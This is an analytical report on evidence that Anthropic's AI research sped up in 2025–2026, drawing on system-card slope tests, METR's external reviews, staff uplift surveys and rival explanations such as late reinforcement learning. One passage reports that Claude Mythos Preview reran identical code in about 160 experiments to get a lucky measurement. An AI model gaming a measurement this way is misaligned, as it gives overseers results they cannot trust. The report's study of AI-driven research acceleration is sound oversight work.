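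Because the bend is so near the end of the data, any unusually good new model will look like an acceleration. Anthropic tried to check for this by rebuilding the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The card gives no figures from that check. In describing its method, Anthropic says the slope ratio was relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but in its conclusion it says the size of the bend varied significantly as it changed the data and the method.

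Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. In its system card, Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the trend for models up to Opus 4.6, a difference within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend. At the trend's slope of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. The slope in the Mythos Preview card was 15.7 points a year, so the estimate of the earlier pace fell by more than a tenth between the two cards.

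Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the test drops such models. That rule is sensible for small, cheap models, but here it excluded Opus 4.7, which was on the old trend, and kept Mythos Preview, which had jumped ahead of it. If Mythos Preview was simply a much larger model, both scores would make sense without faster research. Todd thought this or a fluke was the most plausible explanation.

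Todd also cited outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on trend in Epoch AI's index. One of his readers pointed out that these were conversions of Anthropic's own AECI scores, so they aren't independent measurements. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic had been behind the industry's best models. Mythos Preview could therefore be far above Anthropic's own trend while only catching up with the industry's.

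### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but not that AI had doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic kept the advances secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail, and acknowledged that the interview findings were the evidence it could least support in public. The interviews leave out any gains that Anthropic couldn't trace to a particular advance, and the card doesn't estimate how large those gains were.

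The timing supports Anthropic's explanation. Mythos Preview could not have helped with the research that went into it, so any AI help must have come from weaker models. Todd reports that in February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's staff estimated the average uplift from Mythos Preview at about four times. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require an uplift of roughly 40 times.

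That estimate is much more conservative than some others. Kwa used a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher uplift raised to a fixed power. The table shows the power implied by Anthropic's estimate, the power implied by Todd's estimate that a 1.6-fold uplift makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and the power Kwa used.

| Estimate | Power | Pace of progress with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
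|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| Todd | 0.39 | 1.7 times | 6 times |
| Kwa | 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

If the staff survey was accurate, Mythos Preview would already be fast enough to cross the threshold using Kwa's figure. Todd doubted the survey's accuracy and cited Greenblatt's estimate that the true uplift was about 1.6.

The choice of power matters much less for explaining the Mythos Preview jump. Even with Kwa's figure, the twofold uplift from Opus 4.6 would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, less than the lowest slope ratio of 1.86. Unless the measured jump is too large or staff underestimated how much AI helped them, something other than AI must have contributed.

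In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff credited it with major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had focused on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

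Anthropic relied mainly on judgment in deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company's responsible scaling officer concluded from talking to staff and watching research that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the card's examples, the model followed an optimisation task with about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Even so, Anthropic was less confident in this decision than in its decision for any earlier model.

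### METR's review of the February risk report

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the results would have looked unanimously reassuring.

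Five participants at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. However, the summaries it saw of the conversations gave it no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

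In the April survey for Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Todd contrasted this with Opus 4.6, for which nobody held that view. But Anthropic didn't follow up on the answers for Mythos Preview, as it had for Opus 4.6. The initial answers were similar: five of 16 participants chose an answer above the lowest option for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave one of the higher answers for Mythos Preview. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of a sudden change between the two models.

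METR's objection to Anthropic's reasoning matters more for measuring acceleration. The February report focused on whether AI could fully automate research. METR argued that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the direction of the research. The threshold quoted in the Mythos Preview card covers this case, but Anthropic wrote in the card that such an acceleration was unlikely unless AI could replace many senior researchers or had extreme abilities in a few important areas.

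METR accepted that the risk was very low for reasons outside the report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been publicly available for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, ask more neutral questions and allow answers as low as 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research over time, which would be much more useful for dating a change than another survey.

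METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and published a second version of the review that assumed this correction. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing in either version. METR said it wanted to limit that right to redactions in future.

### From no threshold crossed to 1.7 times

Anthropic's next two Opus models provided little useful data for the slope test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in late May, stated that the model did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model's research abilities to those of Claude Mythos 5, a newer model in the Mythos line. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to replacing researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

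Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 went further in acknowledging a speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than before.

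Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not.

METR nevertheless read both the public version of the report and a private one as part of its work at Anthropic that autumn. In November it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. The report left out later progress because of its July cut-off, but METR's wording suggests that the public version also understated the acceleration during the period it covered.

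By then Anthropic had published higher estimates. According to Zvi, the estimate in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but he doesn't say whether this covers all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. The estimate in the October card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7 times. Zvi compares that number directly with METR's estimate of the growth in AECI scores, so it appears to cover acceleration from all causes.

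Haiku 5.5's card was the latest place where Anthropic published an estimate of the company's progress, but the model did not produce that acceleration itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Haiku 5.5 as a model for quick, repetitive tasks. It completed 3.3% of the challenges in one test of cyberattack skills, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5.

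A ratio of 1.7 could be better evidence of a lasting change than the 4.28 that Anthropic reported in April. If progress stayed 1.7 times as fast as the old pace of 15.5 points a year for a full year, Anthropic's best score would end up about 11 points above the old trend. The April ratio covered only two months, so it implies a gain of less than 9 points above the trend, and nearly all of that gain depends on one model's score.

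The speedup caused by AI could be much smaller than the total speedup. Suppose progress rose from 10 points a year to 17, and AI contributed nothing to the original 10. If AI accounts for 4 of the extra 7 points, progress without it would be 13 points a year, so AI has made progress only 1.3 times as fast. AI has made it 1.7 times as fast only if it accounts for all 7 points.

Some people at METR believe Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that it looked that way to her after reading METR's November report and Anthropic's policy. Her conclusion depends partly on how the policy is read. METR put the total acceleration at 1.9 times, according to The Indian Express, and some of that may have causes other than AI. METR's best estimate would therefore not meet a strict requirement that AI alone double the pace. But the policy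 gives doubling only as an example of a dramatic acceleration, so a somewhat smaller effect could also count.

Anthropic did not dispute METR's overall findings. Sam McCandlish, now the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of them matched his own. He said Anthropic had started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He said the company's forthcoming report on its speed of progress would also explain where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy and set out new safety and security measures. The report would be most useful to outsiders if it gave the AECI score and training-completion date of every frontier model, including unreleased ones, and separately estimated how much of the speed-up AI caused.

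## METR's review inside Anthropic and the dispute over the cause

Anthropic measured and reported its own speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff reviewed the company's progress from the inside to find out how much it had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to hold it back soon.

### What METR could examine

METR's summary of the data it received, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, records crediting progress to particular people, and spending on running agents over time. It also lists figures on how efficient Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, counts of code and pull requests, and internal surveys. Records like these could separate several causes that look the same from outside the company.

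METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects but left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic for much of its data about those models.

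Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on the work. METR believes the two know more about measuring research acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably made the review better, but it also means Anthropic did some of the analysis of its own progress. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

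METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, thezvi reports, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

### A pace about 1.9 times as high

METR's main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, as in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new pace would be about 29 points a year (23 to 43).

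Other ways of looking at the data give quite different answers.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR |
| Range from analysing the benchmarks differently | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times | Lorica |

METR's judgment has a wider range than its confidence interval, which is sensible because the interval can't cover every doubt about the index. The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. If it describes a trend across several companies' models, Anthropic could have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, which would have little effect on the shared trend.

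METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the earlier period begins just after Claude 3 Opus and ends just after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 is the first model after the October 2025 break to set a new high for Anthropic.

In April, moving the break from Opus 4.5 to the next model more than doubled the measured speed-up. A mistake of a few weeks matters much less with a year of data after the break. Suppose progress rose from 15.5 to 29.5 points a year on 1 October 2025. If, a year later, an analyst compared the average pace before and after a break placed two months too early or too late, they would get a ratio of about 1.75 to 1.8 instead of 1.9.

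METR's interval is still too narrow if it was calculated as though October 2025 had been chosen in advance, because the date drew attention only after the scores came in.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which METR gives as a reason its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a speed-up of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.6.

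### What the unreleased models add

Including the unreleased models raises the estimate only slightly, from the 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9 times. They help more in determining whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped once, which is unclear from the public models alone.

thezvi accepts that, based on the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. For an assumed old pace of 15 points a year, the table compares a one-time jump of 7.5 points in April 2026 with a doubling of the pace from October 2025.

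| | Points above the old trend after a one-time jump | Points above the old trend after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| July 2026 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| October 2026 | 7.5 | 15 |

The two explanations predict the same score in April, but by October their predictions differ by 7.5 points, more than the error in most individual scores. Three models that finished training between July and October are therefore useful for distinguishing between the explanations, and thezvi argues that these models' scores rule out the one-time jump.

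The comparison has to use the same kind of date for every model, because using release dates for older models and training-completion dates for the newest would make progress look faster than it was.

The Indian Express reports that METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. Scoring it could extend the trend backwards and show whether progress in 2024 and 2025 really was slow.

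### From faster progress to its cause

METR had expected no great speed-up because gains get harder to find and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's assessment, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in an input other than compute to progress much faster. Anthropic's use of AI grew remarkably in 2026, so it is an obvious candidate once compute is ruled out.

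METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It had compute figures for many areas of training, and a large enough increase should have been easy to see in them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points and nothing else contributes, a company that had been quadrupling its compute every year would have to start multiplying it by about 14 (4^1.9) every year to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

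METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It describes its overall conclusions as subjective, and Infobae reports that it was very uncertain about this number in particular.

If AI contributed nothing to the old pace, an 80% share of a 1.9-fold speed-up means progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. For AI alone to have doubled the pace with the same share, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7-fold, near the top of METR's interval.

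Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on Slack in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

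Even if an uplift of 12 times were right, its effect on overall progress would depend on how much a shortage of computing power holds up research. Anthropic's estimate of how uplift affects progress would convert it into a 1.6-fold speedup in overall progress, while the rule Kwa used would give 3.9-fold. The 1.6 figure agrees with the calculation from METR's 80%, but the range is so wide that some agreement is easy to find.

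Staff told METR in interviews that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were less important, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. Their account fits the low share of research that Claude was leading at the start of 2026. This kind of collaboration also makes the 80% harder to check, because there is no obvious way to divide the credit for an idea that a person and an agent develop together.

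### What changed in October 2025

METR's 80% applies to October 2026, a year after the bend. For late 2025, METR thinks other causes probably played a large role, so it doesn't attribute the start of the speed-up mainly to coding agents.

Two simple histories are consistent with both the average speed-up of 1.9 times and an 80% share for AI at the end of the year. Each starts from an old pace of 10 points a year and assumes everything changes steadily over the year.

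| | Added by other causes | Added by AI | Total pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help grows, October 2025 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| AI's help grows, October 2026 | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| AI replaces other causes, October 2025 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| AI replaces other causes, October 2026 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 19 |

If AI's help simply grew, October 2025 brought only a modest speed-up, and Anthropic is now moving 2.5 times as fast as before. If AI replaced other causes, progress jumped to its new pace in October 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI then took over at just the rate needed to keep that pace steady. The second explanation requires more of a coincidence, and METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates rose further in recent months, which fits the first better.

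A line with a single bend shows only one pace for the whole year, so it hides the difference. Anthropic's scores could show which history is more accurate if the company published enough of them to compare early 2026 with late 2026, along with the dates when training finished.

### Disagreement, well-specified tasks and redactions

Most METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled, but uncutnews.ch reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team. METR and Anthropic researchers were also very unsure how to combine the findings, many of which had more than one plausible interpretation.

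The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that software or a marking scheme can check. The AECI leans towards such tasks, so a model could improve twice as fast on the index without improving twice as fast at vaguer work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. METR also cites signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so it could either overstate or understate progress.

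METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages to redact. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to state whether its findings depended on redacted information. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

In the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

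His explanation is weak evidence about the cause. Every large AI developer already knows that coding agents are useful, so a roadmap worth hiding presumably contains something more specific. That could be a training method, which would point to a cause other than agents, or an unusually effective way of using agents in research.

The dispute over causes also affects Anthropic's safety commitments. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic meets this threshold only if overall progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible reason for the speedup.

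METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is more cautious than Cotra, who believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold but did not work on the review or see the unredacted version. METR judged that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Under the new wording, AI need only be a plausible cause, so the exact share due to AI is less important and the baseline matters more. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher.

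### Late reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

nostalgebraist, who writes about AI, offered a different explanation for Anthropic's bend. OpenAI's trend had roughly doubled in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later and then enjoyed the same burst of progress.

This explanation relies on reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already linked to the industry-wide speed-up of 2024. OpenAI's improvement in 2024 came before the Codex agent existed. If reinforcement learning was enough for OpenAI then, it could have been enough for Anthropic a year later.

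METR's finding on compute does not necessarily count against an explanation based on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning starts out using little compute, it can grow enormously with little effect on total training compute. METR was in a good position to test this because it had separate compute figures for different areas of training, but its headline statement refers only to training compute in general.

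METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, which attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning. If other causes played a large role when the speed-up began, reinforcement learning is the most natural candidate. The two would then disagree mostly about 2026, when METR thinks AI became the main cause of faster progress, while nostalgebraist's explanation implies that reinforcement learning continued to drive it.

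### Company-level bends in the public index

The dates can be checked against Epoch AI's public scores. The table shows how much each company's best score rose each year from August to August, starting in 2023.

| Points gained | Year to August 2024 | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Google | 12.5 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Anthropic | 10.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |

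OpenAI and Google improved most in the year to August 2025, and Anthropic improved most in the following year, as nostalgebraist's explanation requires. The table uses scores on 1 August, so it excludes GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Moving the dates one week later widens the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's gains in the last two years become 21.0 and 11.7 points, and Anthropic's become 14.4 and 18.0.

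Fitting a line with one bend to each company's record-setting scores gives a similar result. OpenAI's bend falls in March or April 2024, when its pace rises from less than 2 points a year to about 16. The earlier pace is so low because GPT-4 kept its lead for so long. The date is probably too early, because the fitted line is continuous and has to start climbing before a sudden jump in scores. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months to August 2024, then by 7.6 points in five weeks when the company released o1-mini and o1-preview.

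The best-fitting bend in Anthropic's score trend falls at the start of October 2025, excluding dates so late that they depend on only one or two models. The pace of improvement rises from 12.5 to 19 points a year, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Using Claude Opus 5 as the latest model instead of the slightly higher-scoring Claude Fable 5 reduces this to about 1.4 times. The public scores match METR's date but show a smaller speed-up. They also exclude the newest unreleased models.

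That agreement on the date is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding a bend in October 2025 to a straight-line fit reduces the squared error by 47%, compared with 37% for a bend in late May 2025 and 33% for one in July 2024. The data include only 14 record-setting Anthropic models, too few to choose confidently between these dates.

Google shows no clear upward bend. Its record-setting scores rose by about 16 points a year between May 2023 and February 2026, although its early models were also catching up with GPT-4. If large-scale reinforcement learning reliably produced a visible bend, Google would probably have one too.

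Part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up after October 2025 is a recovery from the seven slow months before it. Its best public score rose by 15.3 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.1 points in the next seven months, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pace of less than 9 points a year. Anthropic's later pace of 19 points a year is only about 1.2 times its pace in that first year.

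OpenAI moved well ahead during that slow spell. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its best score was less than a point below OpenAI's. The gap had grown to 5.6 points when GPT-5 came out in August, but Fable 5 put Anthropic 0.8 points ahead in June 2026. Anthropic could have neglected reinforcement learning and then caught up, but a disappointing training run or a late delivery of new chips could also explain this pattern.

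### Problems with the reinforcement-learning account

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only five months after OpenAI released its own. The model raised Anthropic's best score by 7.5 points in four months, a gain similar to the one OpenAI got from o1-mini and o1-preview. If reinforcement learning explains the bend in October 2025, Anthropic must have achieved this first gain with little compute and then waited months before scaling up. That is possible, since early reinforcement learning used very little compute, but the public scores can't show when the scaling began.

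The length of Anthropic's fast period is a more serious problem. OpenAI gained 18 points in the eight months from August 2024 to the release of o3 in April 2025, a rate of 26 points a year. From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its ordinary models improved by only about 11 points a year. If Anthropic had started a similar fast period in October 2025, it should have slowed down by about June 2026. METR found that it was still improving at roughly twice its old pace in October.

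Anthropic could have spread its growth in reinforcement learning over a longer period, so a fast year doesn't rule out this explanation. A second fast year would be much harder to explain this way, because cheap growth in reinforcement learning can't last indefinitely.

Model size may also have contributed, as Todd suggested for Mythos Preview. Consistent with this, Opus 4.7, from a smaller class, stayed on the old trend. But a reader commenting on Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos Preview suggested that if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's outputs, a practice called distillation, Opus might have fallen below the trend without that training. METR's results for the newest models weaken the idea of a single jump, but not the idea that size explains some of the rise in early 2026.

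### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree most about what happens next.

| Main cause | Anthropic's next models | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents and other AI help | Stay fast or speed up further | Speed up after their own use of agents becomes heavy |
| Late reinforcement learning | Slow down as cheap growth runs out | No new speed-up, since they have already had theirs |
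| Larger models | Return to the old pace from a higher level | Jump when they move to a larger class of model |

Suppose Anthropic's pace on the public index fell from 19 points a year to its earlier 12.5 in November 2026. Its scores would fall below the faster trend by 6.5 points a year, so the gap would take about seven months to reach 4 points, roughly the error in a single score. Outsiders could therefore probably recognise the slowdown by June 2027. A slowdown by then would support late reinforcement learning as the cause of the faster pace.

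A slowdown could have another cause, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If Anthropic acts on this, its models' scores could level off even while agents make its researchers much faster. An analyst would need to know whether the company had cancelled or delayed training runs.

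If agents are the main cause and their effect compounds, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, because each better model would speed up research on its successor. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this process leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. METR saw no strong evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the review, so it has little confidence in this finding.

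OpenAI offers the best test because its burst of progress from reinforcement learning came before its engineers used agents heavily. The hours agents worked per OpenAI researcher began to rise steeply in May 2026. With a nine-month lead time, the first clear gains would reach released models around February 2027. If agents then doubled the pace of OpenAI's ordinary models from about 12 points a year to 24, the extra progress would pass 4 points by June 2027. If agents made the pace 1.5 times as fast, the extra progress would not pass 4 points until October.

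A speed-up at OpenAI in 2027 would be difficult to attribute to late reinforcement learning, but it could still have causes other than coding agents, such as a new training method or a large increase in computing power. OpenAI's safety pauses could also delay a speed-up. If OpenAI's researchers use agents as heavily as Anthropic's do and its pace stays at 12 points a year through 2027, Anthropic's speed-up probably depended on something besides agents.

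Google is a weaker test. Its public figures don't show when its AI researchers began relying on agents, so the lead time has no known starting date. Google also set only two new company records between November 2025 and early August 2026, and with so few models, even a large change in pace could go unnoticed for a year.

None of these predictions can establish what started the speed-up in October 2025, because agents could become the main cause of progress in 2026 even if reinforcement learning started the speed-up. Only Anthropic's records can establish that. The most useful record would be the amount of compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on each model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. A steep rise beginning with the autumn 2025 models would strongly support nostalgebraist's explanation. If the amount had been growing at the same rate since early 2025, Anthropic would have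 to look for another cause.
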